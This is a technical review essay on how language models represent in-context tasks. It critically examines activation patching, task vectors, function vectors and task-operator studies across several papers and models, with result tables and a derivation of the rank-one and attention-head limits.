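*How to use and interpret activation patching* uses logic gates to describe the same problem. If either A or B is enough to produce an output, removing one changes nothing, and restoring one to a broken run brings the output back. If both are needed, removing either one breaks the output, and restoring only one changes nothing. Cheng and Zhang's patches combine the two tests because they remove part of one task while adding part of another. A cleaner experiment would put activity from one source demonstration into a prompt whose other demonstrations show no consistent task. That activity could then produce the source task if it were a redundant copy, but not if it were only one part of a code.

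Cheng and Zhang base their case for low redundancy on how many output positions they had to replace. These are averages over three pairs that transfer well, with ten random choices of positions for each number:

| Positions replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

They call this a sharp threshold, but they tested nothing between 10 and about 19 positions, so transfer could rise steadily over that range, by about nine percentage points per position. Also, each demonstration has about four positions, so most random choices of ten would leave every demonstration at least partly intact. The target demonstrations could then still influence which task the model performs. The same objection applies to replacing every other position (2 percent transfer) or only the first or last token of each output part (0 percent).

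The replacement succeeded 0 percent of the time with one, two or three source demonstrations, and 93 percent of the time with five. Cheng and Zhang did not test four. They infer that the encoding needs a minimum number of demonstrations, but the model reached 94 percent accuracy with three demonstrations in ordinary prompts, so three must carry enough information about the task. The replacement more likely failed because of the target demonstrations that presumably remained in place.

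If all votes counted equally, three transplants would still win by three to two. But a transplanted vote may count for less than an original one, because the average is an imperfect substitute and information from the target demonstrations has already reached the query in the first few layers. If it counted half as much, three transplants would lose by 1.5 to 2, and four would win by 2 to 1. The weight of one half is hypothetical, but it shows that three transplants could fail even if the task representation is redundant.

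The number of target demonstrations made almost no difference. Transfer was 33.3 percent with one, two, three or five and 32.1 percent with eight, apparently averaged over pairs that transfer well and pairs that don't. Cheng and Zhang take this as evidence against redundancy, but redundancy would give the same result if the patch covered every target demonstration, since none of the original votes would remain. With one target demonstration, the patch can have inserted only one demonstration's worth of activity, yet it worked as well as with five, which is hard to explain if each of five demonstrations holds an irreplaceable part of the task. Cheng and Zhang don't explain how they fitted five source demonstrations into one, so this argument is only suggestive.

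Either arrangement may occur, depending on the task. The erasure experiments in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* suggested that the model holds redundant copies for capital cities, but partial evidence in each answer for an arbitrary rule about strings. Most of Cheng and Zhang's tasks are like the capital-cities task, because a single example, such as "cat → CAT", nearly identifies the task.

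### Damage at the query

Cheng and Zhang call the query position necessary because noise at its first token sharply lowers accuracy up to layer 14. In early layers, however, that noise may destroy the query word. Patches there have the same problem. Each patch is an average over ten prompts with different queries, so it overwrites "cat", and the model could not answer "CAT" even if the new task had been transferred intact. Zero transfer at that token in early layers is therefore no evidence about where the task is represented.

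By layer 14 the explanation must be different. Replacing the vector at the same token with another task's average also removes most information about the particular word, yet accuracy stayed at 93 percent, so the model evidently no longer depends much on that position. The noise had three times the usual spread of activity at the layer where it was added, so it probably did damage by disturbing the tokens that attend to that position.

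### The peak at layer 8

For upper case into repetition, replacing all demonstration tokens gave these results:

| Layer | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 5% | 15% | 96% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 10% | 8% |

Cheng and Zhang propose that templates form at the demonstrations up to layer 8 and are gathered at the query between layers 8 and 14, and that the model has fixed the format by layer 16. In the other three models, the best layer was also about 30 percent of the way through the network.

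The decline after layer 8 fits this account, because changing the demonstrations should matter less once their information has reached later tokens. The decline also weakens one of the single-position results, because Cheng and Zhang report separator patches only for layer 14, where replacing every demonstration token gave just 18 percent.

The low values before layer 8 are harder to interpret. Gao and Gao point out that some patches are guaranteed to succeed. If two prompts differ only at their label tokens, exchanging the keys and values at those tokens in every layer must reproduce the other prompt's answer in any transformer. Similar reasoning applies to Cheng and Zhang's patch. Replacing the activity at every demonstration token after the first layer with activity from one real source prompt of the same layout would be almost the same as swapping the demonstrations, so the model should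 perform the source task nearly as well as usual, rather than 5 percent of the time.

The averaging is a likely cause. Vectors in early layers mostly reflect individual words, and an average over ten unrelated words doesn't represent any of them. By layer 8, what the ten prompts have in common may make up more of each vector, which would make the average usable. If so, the rise up to layer 8 shows when averaging starts to work, not when the model forms its representation of the task. Patching from single prompts instead of averages would test this.

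### Formats or rules

According to the output-template hypothesis, the demonstrations carry the form of the answer, such as "one word" or "a word, a space and a word", and this form is what transfers. Cheng and Zhang tested the idea with pairs of tasks that share a rule but write the answer differently:

| Source answers | Target answers | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | CAT. | 0% |
| 5 | five | 0% |
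| cat cat | cat, cat | 90% |
| positive / negative | good / bad | 100% |
| good / bad | positive / negative | 95% |
| positive / negative | + / − | 55% |
| + / − | positive / negative | 25% |

They conclude that different formats block transfer and compatible ones allow it. But the rule is the same in each pair, so only the format can transfer, and success means that the model adopted the source's format. Zero transfer from "CAT" to "CAT." therefore means that the format did not transfer, which is odd if the patch transfers formats. It's also unclear why the patch could remove a comma between two words but not a period after a single word.

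The sentiment results support a narrower claim, that the patch carried the answer words into the target prompt. By the paper's own definition of transfer, the patched model answered "positive" in a prompt whose demonstrations used "good" and "bad". Cheng and Zhang conclude nearly the opposite, that the template is abstract and separate from the label words. This would follow only if the scoring also accepted the target prompt's labels, but then a patch with no effect could also score 100 percent.

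Liu found that models treat the demonstrated labels as the available answers, which fits with the evidence that the set of answers can move. Liu also found signs that the answer set and the meaning of the query act separately. In Llama-3.2-1B, even when every demonstration had the opposite label, the sensible answer scored higher under the logit lens almost every time at layers 9 to 11, but never by layer 14.

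Most of Cheng and Zhang's successful tasks don't separate the output format from the rule. For example, if the model copies the query into the template "a word in capitals", it has carried out the rule. Letter counting comes closer to separating them, because "answer with a digit" doesn't determine which digit, though the number of letters may still be the most natural digit to give for a word.

Gao and Gao swap a sentence for one of the opposite class, which separates the two much better because it changes only the pairing of class and label, not the format or the labels themselves. In Qwen3-4B, patching only the keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 2.35 of the 2.87 nats lost in the swap, so the label positions must carry information about the rule. In Llama-3.2-3B, the base version of Cheng and Zhang's main model, the whole effect was only 0.23 nats, and it passed through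 the label tokens in layers 7 to 20.

Cheng and Zhang's statements about token counts also conflict. Their main text claims that transfer depends on answers having the same number of tokens, while an appendix says that token counts don't explain it. The evidence is poor on both sides:

- For the claim, they patched repetition into a task where "cat 3" calls for "cat cat cat". Transfer was 100 percent when the number was 2 and zero when it was 3 or 4. But with the number 2, both tasks give "cat cat", so an unpatched model would score just as well.
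- Against the claim, they cite upper case into repetition, which transfers although the answers average 1.8 and 2.0 tokens. That is hardly a mismatch. They also cite doubling into letter counting, where the token counts match but transfer is impossible because words can't be doubled.

The remaining hypothesis is that patches at the demonstrations can change the answer's form and the words available for it, and that they often fail when tasks differ in these respects. The experiments don't show that the rule is missing. Cheng and Zhang allow that the template may be a "readout format" for a more abstract representation.

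### Changing the votes or changing the count

Hendel and colleagues did override conflicting demonstrations by patching only the final arrow. The equivalent token in Cheng and Zhang's prompts is the colon after the query, which is not among the positions they list for their single patches. Cheng and Zhang therefore changed one position's contribution to the task representation, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced the result of combining those contributions.

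The layers at which patches work fit this explanation. Patches at the demonstrations work best in early layers and lose most of their effect by the middle layers, where patches at the final token work best. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* found the same order within one model. Li and colleagues likewise found that a probe can identify the task throughout the prompt, while activity that transfers the task appears only at certain tokens. So the probe's perfect score at the last demonstration token was not a good reason to expect a patch there to work.

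Cheng and Zhang propose instead that single task and function vectors work because averaging over many prompts captures the distributed information. But the vectors in their own failed single-position patches were averages over ten prompts, and Hendel and colleagues' successful vectors each came from a single prompt. Position explains the difference in results better than averaging does, so Cheng and Zhang's advice that steering a task requires coordinated changes at many positions is too strong.

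Patching the final colon in Cheng and Zhang's own prompts at layers 8 to 16 would test this directly. If the model then answered "CAT" where the demonstrations call for "cat cat", the two sets of results would agree. Otherwise, differences in the models, the tasks or the averaging would have to explain the disagreement. Letter counting would be a good source task, because an answer such as "cat cat" has several tokens, and a vector at the colon might determine only the first.

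## When the representation is active, and how much of a task it covers

Tasks with one-word answers can't show how long a task vector's influence lasts. They also don't show whether the model has the task in a usable form throughout the prompt or only just before it answers. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied both questions in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion.

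Their prompts put "Q:" before each input and, on a new line, "A:" before each answer. Every demonstration contains the same five format tokens: "Q", a colon, a line break, "A" and a second colon. The prompt ends with the second colon after the query. Because the format tokens are the same in every task, any difference in activity at those tokens must come from the surrounding text.

The experiments covered 14 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, choosing a word from a list and counting the fruits in a list of three. Another 16 tasks required several outputs.

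### Task identity and usable task vectors

Li and colleagues trained linear probes to identify eleven of the simple tasks from the activity at a single format token after eight demonstrations. At layer 29 of the largest Gemma model, the probes were 94 to nearly 100 percent accurate at each of the five format tokens, compared with about 9 percent for guessing.

They then tested whether the same activity could make the model perform the task. They copied the activity vector from each format token into the matching token of a zero-shot prompt, searching for the best layer for each token separately. The vector from the second colon restored performance on most of the tasks. Vectors from the other four tokens restored little, except on a few tasks such as matching products with companies and choosing the first of five words. The second is a weak exception because models often choose the first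 word without any demonstrations.

There seem to be two kinds of task representation. One, which Li and colleagues call inert, identifies the task at nearly every format token but has little effect when moved. The other can make the model perform the task and appears mainly at the token just before the answer.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might have detected only vocabulary, but some of their tasks rule this out. Reversing a list and choosing its last word, for instance, can use the same words. Li and colleagues trained probes on the other format tokens and tested them at the second colon. The probes identified the right list task 75 to 81 percent of the time, against about 6 percent by chance, and were always right on the remaining tasks. The other tokens therefore carry information about the operation as well as the topic, in a form that partly matches the activity at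 the second colon.

Unlike in Cheng and Zhang's failed patches, the target prompt here has no demonstrations to compete with the patch. Either something the model needs to perform the task is missing from the activity at "Q" or the line break, or the activity is complete but later layers don't read it from that position.

To help separate these explanations, Li and colleagues took activity from the other format tokens and put it at the final colon, where the model normally has its task vector. Activity from the first colon, the one after "Q", helped to restore some tasks. That colon evidently holds usable task information that has little effect in its original position, so "inert" is too strong a description of it, at least. They also did the reverse, putting the final colon's vector at other tokens of the zero-shot prompt, and in Qwen3 several of those positions worked. Success varied a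 lot by task and model.

The tests also covered only format tokens. Li and colleagues did not patch the answers inside the demonstrations, where *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* found vectors that carry a task.

Function vectors gave similar results in Qwen3. Even when Li and colleagues selected the heads and layer separately for each token, the vectors mostly worked only if they came from the final colon. In Gemma 3, the researchers could not get function vectors to induce tasks at all, so the Gemma results come from task vectors alone. They suspect that the residual stream in these models grows so large in later layers that an added vector needs scaling up.

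### How the vector improves with more examples

Li and colleagues extracted the vector at the final colon after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations. On most simple tasks, accuracy with the vector rose roughly in proportion to the model's ordinary accuracy. The vector at this one position must therefore combine evidence from many demonstrations.

Vectors from different prompts for the same task also became more alike as the number of demonstrations grew. Their length tended to shrink, although on some tasks it first increased. Li and colleagues interpret this as the vector losing noise and settling on a stable value.

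The ability to restore the task almost disappears between one answer and the next query's final colon, then returns stronger. Li and colleagues call this "just-in-time" processing. These results don't fit the idea that the model keeps a running estimate of the task and refines it at each token. A transformer doesn't need such an estimate if each new colon gathers task information directly from the earlier answers, as Bakalova and colleagues found for the final prompt token.

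Two counting tasks in Gemma 3 did not follow the pattern. In one, the model counts the fruits in a list such as "lime, newt, bunny", and in the other, it counts the colours. Gemma's ordinary accuracy improved with more demonstrations, but even after 32, the vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. Since only a few number words are possible answers in these tasks, a vector that conveyed only "answer with a small number" would already get some answers right. An earlier version of the paper listed a third failure, choosing the middle word of five.

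Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs intermediate steps that the model doesn't compress into one vector, or that an injected vector can't restart. The patching method may also be at fault. By the middle layers, the vector at the final colon might already hold partial results about the list, such as "lime is a fruit", and patching would delete them by replacing the whole vector with one from a dummy query with a different list. Li and colleagues mention this possibility and note that adding a vector, as Todd and colleagues did, might work better than replacing one.

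In Qwen3, the same two counting tasks failed by the same standard, and so did translating English into French and choosing the first of five words. Choosing the first word is about as simple as a list task can be, so a need for intermediate steps can't explain every failure. Whether a task fits into one vector depends partly on the model.

### One injection and several outputs

For longer answers, Li and colleagues injected a task vector once, at the final colon, and let the model write the rest. They scored each output separately. To measure how the effect changed over the answer, they used only queries that the model answered entirely correctly with eight demonstrations, so the later outputs were within its ability.

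| Task | Query | Correct answer | Effect of one injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three antonyms | fall, everybody, intact | rise, nobody, broken | Continues to some extent |
| Reverse a list | donut, sad, who | who, sad, donut | Continues to some extent |
| First, middle and last of five | dolphin, beyond, curtain, pillow, intuitive | dolphin, curtain, intuitive | First output only |
| Antonym, capital, French | upper, Greece, artists | lower, Athens, artistes | First output only |

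Accuracy fell from one output to the next on many tasks, most sharply when each word called for a different task. Li and colleagues conclude that a task vector tends to cover the smallest part of a task that makes sense by itself.

Some tasks may last longer because the model's own output indicates what the task is. Once the model has written "rise" for "fall", the text contains an example of an antonym, and the next word can follow the same pattern. Likewise, an answer that starts with the last word of a list suggests reversal. But an answer that starts with "dolphin", the first word of the list, suggests copying, and the next word to copy would be "beyond". The output "lower" doesn't indicate that the answer for Greece should be its capital. If this explanation is right, the vector needn't last any longer on the antonym task, because the text already provides the pattern. Li and colleagues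 did not test this, but an experimenter could do so by replacing the first output with an unrelated word and checking whether the second was still correct.

The injected vector also stays at the colon after the first output, and later tokens can attend to it in every layer above the injection. In the layers below, the colon still has its zero-shot activity. If a new token normally gets task information in those lower layers, it can't get the injected vector there, and the fading would be partly a result of patching at a single layer.

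Li and colleagues state the same limitation more generally. They patched one token at one layer, so their test could miss a representation spread over several tokens or layers. They also warn that the results may not extend to natural text, where tasks rarely divide so neatly.

### A two-part task, token by token

One of the mixed tasks asks for the antonym of one word and then the company behind a product. Given "opponent, iDisk", the answer is "ally, Apple". If each word is one token, the process runs as follows:

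1. At "Q", the first colon and the other format tokens, the activity identifies the whole two-part task. Probes trained on these tokens recognised this particular combination at the final colon every time.
2. At the final colon, the model must produce "ally". A vector from this position can set the antonym task in a zero-shot prompt, but not the company task that follows.
3. At "ally", the model must produce a comma.
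4. At the comma, it must produce "Apple". The word "iDisk" is available earlier in the prompt, but the model needs to know what to do with it.

Probes can thus identify the whole task at the final colon, but only its first half is usable there. Li and colleagues also found that vectors for an antonym task form separate clusters depending on whether the antonym stands alone or begins a longer answer. The vector may contain some information about what comes next, but not enough to make the model produce it. The clusters are weaker evidence than the probes because the queries also differ in length, with one word in some and two or three in others, and this could explain the separation.

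To find out what the comma contributes, Li and colleagues injected vectors there in zero-shot prompts. One set of vectors came from the final colon of prompts with eight demonstrations, and the other from the comma at the same place in such prompts. These are the average accuracies over the mixed tasks:

| Model | Next output, colon vector | Next output, matching comma vector | Any further outputs, matching comma vector |
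|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% | 1.6% |

The colon vector fails even when it sits right before the second answer, which rules out the explanation that it contains the full task but is too far away. The comma has its own vector for the next subtask, and in three-part answers that vector doesn't carry over to the third part. Anyone steering such an answer would have to intervene again for each part.

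Comma injections alone did not fully restore the later subtasks either. They restored the next subtask less than half the time, a lower rate than a task vector achieves when the same kind of task stands alone. Li and colleagues suggest that the complete representation of a later subtask may combine activity at the colon and the comma. They do not report injecting at both positions, which would be the natural way to test this.

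### Composite tasks on a larger scale

These mixed tasks are artificial, and there are only six combinations. Tikhonov and colleagues built their much larger collection of 3,096 tasks from Alpaca, a public set of instructions written by an OpenAI model. They kept the instructions that allow at least 30 different inputs with checkable answers. Two Qwen models then wrote the examples for each task. The original experiments used Llama-3-8B, and the version of the paper for the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2026 student workshop adds Qwen-3-8B.

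Grades from the language model judge agreed closely with one human annotator's on a sample of 50 outputs. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.85 for correctness and 0.87 for format.

The best layer in Qwen was 24 of 36, two thirds of the way through the network, compared with 15 of 32 in Llama. The best layer in one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the best layer in another, even when the models are about the same size. Correctness rose sharply at the best layer for tasks whose instructions begin with "convert", "classify" or "analyze", but was about the same at every layer for "edit" and "describe" tasks.

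The vectors did well on one-step changes, such as turning a statement into a question or rewriting it from another point of view. They did badly on sorting lists, classifying several items or matching items with their attributes, although the models could do these tasks from demonstrations. Asked to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark", the patched model repeated the three words in different orders and gave no categories. Tikhonov and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of subtasks. But the harder tasks also tend to have longer answers, and the paper gives examples of each kind of task without counting how many fail.

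Their experiment with car advertisements is more controlled. Each of seven demonstrations turns a description into a short record in JSON, a common data format, such as {"color":"green","city":"Berlin","model":"FB"}. The model then writes a record for a new car without demonstrations. Tikhonov and colleagues measured the probability of the correct next token at six points in the record, for 100 descriptions. They compared no intervention, one vector applied at the arrow before the record, and a new vector applied at each step, taken from the matching token of a demonstration.

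| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Matching vector at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The field names "color", "city" and "model" are weak evidence for subtask vectors. They are the same in every demonstration, so a vector from the token before "color" could simply contain that word as a finished answer. The values are much stronger evidence, because the new car's colour and city are different and the language model has to find them in the description.

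In a single record that Tikhonov and colleagues worked through in Llama-3-8B, each value follows a colon, but the vectors from different colons were not interchangeable. When the language model had to give the new car's colour, injecting the vector from the colon before "green" in the demonstration produced the correct answer, "gray". Vectors from the colons before the demonstration's city and car model did not. At the city step, the text alone was enough for the language model to answer correctly, but injecting the vector from either the colour step or the car model step made it fail.

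Scope alone doesn't explain another result from the same record. At the arrow, the model should first write the opening bracket and quotation mark, but no vector from the demonstration's record made it do so, not even the one from the demonstration's own arrow. If a task vector covers whatever comes next, that one should have produced at least these characters. In the first version of their paper, Tikhonov and colleagues remarked that the first "real" task vector appeared at the opening bracket and not at the arrow. Using layer 15 for every step may also have contributed, since it was the best layer on average but not necessarily for punctuation.

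The comparison in the table favors the matching vectors, because they are injected at every step and the single vector only once. A fairer control would inject the arrow's vector at every step too. Li and colleagues' colon vectors at the comma come close to that control, and they failed almost completely. Using more vectors doesn't always help. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, a variant with several vectors scored within about 1.4 percentage points of one vector in each of five groups of tasks, although the paper also argues that a single vector can't hold enough information for some complex tasks. The gain in the car records came from having the right vector at each step.

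Some composite tasks have two steps but only one output, such as naming a country's capital in upper case. The model has no comma between outputs at which to set up the second step, so it must do both steps before it starts the output. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 two-step tasks and found that models learn the subtasks at different depths and carry them out in sequence across the layers. A composite task may therefore be spread over layers as well as tokens, and a vector from one layer could miss part of it even at the right token.

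## What a single added vector cannot express

A task vector can also fail when the answer is a single token and the model does the task easily from demonstrations. In this prompt, each letter switches case:

```
a → A
B → b
c → C
D →
```

LLaMA-7B gets every query of this kind right with ten demonstrations, but gets only 55 percent right with a task vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, by Yuxin Dong and colleagues, predicted this failure from the conjecture that a task vector acts like one representative example. Patching the vector into "D →" would then be like showing the model a single example, which can't illustrate both directions.

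### One representative example

The conjecture comes from linear transformers, which are simplified models that have no feed-forward blocks and compute attention without the usual exponentials. Each prompt gives inputs x₁ to xₙ and outputs yᵢ = W·xᵢ, where every x and y is a list of d numbers and W is a d-by-d matrix that changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to give W·x for a new x. Earlier work had shown that the best one-layer model estimates W from the demonstrations as

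W′ ∝ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ

and answers with W′·x. (The product yxᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row r and column c is y's r-th number times x's c-th.)

This estimate requires each x and its y to be together in one token, but real prompts keep them apart, usually with an arrow between them. Dong and colleagues analysed prompts in that format, with a blank token for the arrow. They found solutions in which the first layer joins each input to its output and also writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations at each arrow. Leaving out constants, the sum has two halves:

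x̄ = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ and ȳ = Σᵢ βᵢyᵢ

The arrow's vector now has an input half and an output half, like a demonstration. If a researcher moves this vector into a prompt with only a query, the later layers use it as the only demonstration and estimate W′ ∝ ȳx̄ᵀ.

The proof shows that, in models whose weights have a restricted form, such solutions are points where the gradient of the training loss is zero. It doesn't show that training must end there. Small models that Dong and colleagues trained did end up with weights close to the predicted ones, and on suitably simple regression problems the models' task vectors worked about as well as one real demonstration. But the vectors at the arrows didn't help these models in ordinary training. They helped only when the researchers deleted tokens at random during training, because the vectors then served as backup copies of the demonstrations.

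Real language models show some evidence of the same process. In one model, information from the answers of all the demonstrations reached the final arrow just before layer 13, where injecting a task vector worked best. When Dong and colleagues altered one demonstration at a time, later ones affected the vector more than earlier ones, as the theory predicts for models that can only attend backwards. Wang and colleagues' fitted weights also rose toward the last demonstration when demonstrations could not attend to one another. The conjecture would also explain why the logit lens turns a vector for capitals into a list of cities, since half of the vector would be a blend of the answers. These results support the idea that the vector is a weighted sum of demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence that later layers use the sum as if it were a single example.

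### What the rank-one limit rules out

The matrix ȳx̄ᵀ has rank one. It maps every input x to ȳ multiplied by the number x̄·x, so all its outputs lie on one line. Suppose that such a matrix has to turn "a" into "A" and "A" into "a". Both results lie on the same line, so the vector for "A" must be a multiple c of the vector for "a". Applying the matrix twice multiplies the vector for "a" by c² and has to bring back the original, so c is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore swap two vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites.

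Dong and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B by combining ordinary tasks with their reverses. These are accuracies with ten demonstrations, or with a task vector from such a prompt:

| Task | One way, demonstrations | One way, task vector | Both ways, demonstrations | Both ways, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present to gerund | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
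| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Present to past tense | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The case and gerund tasks are the best evidence, because the model can do them in both directions when given demonstrations. The past-tense task is weaker evidence, because its two-way version is hard even with demonstrations. In the case task, the patched model usually gave the right letter, but whether it was uppercase or lowercase seemed random.

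Copying and antonyms were exceptions, scoring 0.98 and 0.73 with the vector and 1.00 and 0.83 with demonstrations. Dong and colleagues count both as support for the theory, since a copy is identical to its input and an antonym is roughly its opposite. This goes beyond the proof, which covers only a single pair of vectors. A rank-one matrix can't copy two letters whose vectors point in different directions, or map France and Japan to different capitals. Taken literally, the limit would rule out most tasks that task vectors do well. But a real model already has the capitals in its weights, so the vector only has to identify the task.

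Blending could explain the failures on two-way tasks without the rank-one limit. If a task vector is a weighted sum over demonstrations, half of its terms push the output toward upper case and half toward lower case. Xiong, Cai and colleagues found that blending two task vectors gives some probability to both answers, and such a blend would produce the right letter in an arbitrary case. Copying and finding antonyms would not have this problem because the instruction is the same in both directions.

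If one vector acts like one demonstration, several vectors should do better. Dong and colleagues put a different task vector at every arrow in prompts that also contained one to four real demonstrations. On two-way tasks, this raised accuracy over a single vector at the last arrow by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points in LLaMA-13B and by less than one point in Pythia-12B. Adding real demonstrations helped much more. With a single vector, going from one demonstration to four raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy from 60 to 70 percent.

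Dong and colleagues suggest that the extra vectors add little because only the last arrow can attend to the whole prompt, so the model relies mostly on that one. Another likely reason is that every extra vector came from a prompt that mixed both directions, so five of them don't separate the directions any better than one does. Using several vectors helped more on the composite tasks of Tikhonov and colleagues, where each vector matched its own step of the answer. Adding vectors together can also work. *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision–Language Models* (2026) found that, in image-and-text models, the sum of the subtasks' vectors approximates the vector for a complex task.

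### How demonstrations change an attention head

The linear model leaves out the softmax, the step that makes a head's attention weights sum to one. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from that step and derive a different limit on fixed vectors. (This is not the team that studied mixed prompts.)

Take one head at one token of the query. Let eⱼ be the exponential of its attention score for token j, and let cⱼ be the value that it would copy from there. Write D for the sum of eⱼ over the demonstrations and R for the sum over the remaining tokens. The head's output is

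u = (Σ_rest eⱼcⱼ + Σ_demos eⱼcⱼ) / (R + D)

If the head could not see the demonstrations, the other tokens would share all its attention, and the output would be

u′ = Σ_rest eⱼcⱼ / R

The sum over the remaining tokens is thus R·u′. Substituting this into the expression for u gives

u = w·u′ + b, with w = R / (R + D) and b = Σ_demos eⱼcⱼ / (R + D)

The number w is the share of attention left for tokens outside the demonstrations, and b is what the head copies from the demonstrations. Demonstrations therefore shrink the output the head would have produced without them and also add to it, whereas a fixed vector can only add.

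Suppose that w = 0.4 and b = (0, 0.6). For one query, the output without demonstrations is u′ = (1, 0), and the output with them is 0.4·(1, 0) + (0, 0.6) = (0.4, 0.6), a shift of (−0.6, 0.6). For another query, u′ = (0, 1), and the demonstrations change nothing, because 0.4·(0, 1) + (0, 0.6) = (0, 1). Adding the shift from the first query would give (−0.6, 1.6) instead.

The correct shift is b − (1 − w)·u′, which depends on the query through u′. A shift taken from one query is wrong for another by (1 − w) times the difference between their u′ values. Fixed shifts should therefore work well except at heads that both attend substantially to the demonstrations and respond strongly to the query.

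### From an identity to a task operator

The algebraic identity holds exactly for any group of tokens in any prompt, so it can't by itself explain in-context learning. Also, u′ isn't quite what the head would compute in a zero-shot prompt, because after the first layer the query's own tokens already contain information from the demonstrations. The identity is useful because of the finding that w and b change little from one query to the next.

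Xiong and colleagues measured w and b over 32 queries per task, in four models and three tasks. For 81 percent of combinations of layer, token and head, the standard deviation of w was less than a tenth of its mean. For 92 percent, the vectors b had an average cosine similarity above 0.9. The pattern of w also stayed nearly the same with eight different demonstrations, with correlations of at least 0.96. But some of the unstable combinations may matter a good deal. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at removing duplicates from a list rose from 20 to 29 percent when they averaged over 24 queries instead of 8, although overall stability barely changed.

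A task operator is the full set of averaged values of w and b. It works like this:

1. Run the model on eight demonstrations and a query, and compute w and b for every head at every token of the query and of the model's answer.
2. Repeat this for 32 queries and average the results. Each template token, such as "Output", keeps its own values. The tokens of the input share one average per head, and so do the tokens of the answer.
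3. Run the model on a new query without demonstrations. At every layer and token, multiply each head's output by its w and add its b.
4. Do the same at each token that the model generates.

No training is involved. Because w multiplies the head's output for the current query, the effect changes with the input even though w and b stay fixed. Saglam and colleagues' learned weights instead multiply stored averages.

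### Four models and eight tasks

Xiong and colleagues tested operators in instruction-tuned Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two tasks use single words, and three use lists of 5 to 12 letters. The other three need written reasoning: GSM8K has arithmetic word problems, MATH500 has competition mathematics, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

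| Task | Eight demonstrations | Query alone | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 69 | 0 | 49 | 37 | 67 |
| Singular to plural | 83 | 0 | 65 | 54 | 75 |
| Write a list in upper case | 100 | 0 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Reverse a list | 67 | 0 | 9 | 21 | 60 |
| Remove duplicates | 77 | 0 | 9 | 57 | 66 |
| GSM8K | 91 | 59 | 74 | 64 | 79 |
| MATH500 | 61 | 19 | 26 | 22 | 51 |
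| GPQA-Diamond | 35 | 21 | 23 | 20 | 33 |

The gap is largest for reversing a list, where the operator recovers most of the accuracy that demonstrations give and the fixed vectors recover little. The function vector does much better at removing duplicates, averaging 56 percent over ten random draws of demonstrations, compared with 64 percent for the operator. So a fixed vector can evidently handle at least one task in which the answer depends on the whole input.

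The gains on reasoning tasks may be partly due to format. Xiong and colleagues score only the text after the words "The answer is", and they limit the model's output to 512 tokens. Given only the query, Qwen3-8B scored 59 percent on GSM8K and the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 75, but with demonstrations both scored about 90. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at arithmetic, so many of its answers probably came in the wrong form or too late, and the demonstrations corrected that.

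Xiong and colleagues also applied an operator from GSM8K to the other reasoning tasks. In Qwen3-4B it scored 51 percent on MATH500, the same as MATH500's own operator, but only 22 percent on GPQA-Diamond, where the task's own operator scored 33. They interpret the success on MATH500 as evidence of a reusable component of step-by-step reasoning. A habit of writing short solutions that end in the expected words could also explain these results, since it would transfer to MATH500 but help less on GPQA-Diamond, where the answers are letters.

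The operator did not improve accuracy in every case. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, demonstrations raised accuracy only from 28 to 29 percent, and the operator lowered it to 25. On GPQA-Diamond, Llama-3.2-3B scored 26 percent from the query alone, 24 with demonstrations and 23 with the operator, all close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Xiong and colleagues see these cases as a sign that the operator reproduces the effect of demonstrations instead of improving accuracy in general. The evidence is weak, because an operator that did nothing useful would score about the same.

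The prompt format also mattered. When Xiong and colleagues replaced "Input" and "Output" with a bare arrow in prompts to Qwen3-8B, the operator's accuracy at removing duplicates fell from 66 to 8 percent, while accuracy with demonstrations fell from 77 to 35 percent. The operator may have done worse because a bare arrow leaves it very few template tokens to act on.

Large numbers of demonstrations cause a different problem. As they take up more of a head's attention, w approaches zero and little of the query's own signal remains. In Llama-3.1-8B, operators for reversal and duplicates got better and then worse as demonstrations were added. Averaging eight operators, each from a separate set of eight demonstrations, avoided this and raised accuracy on duplicates from 28 to 46 percent.

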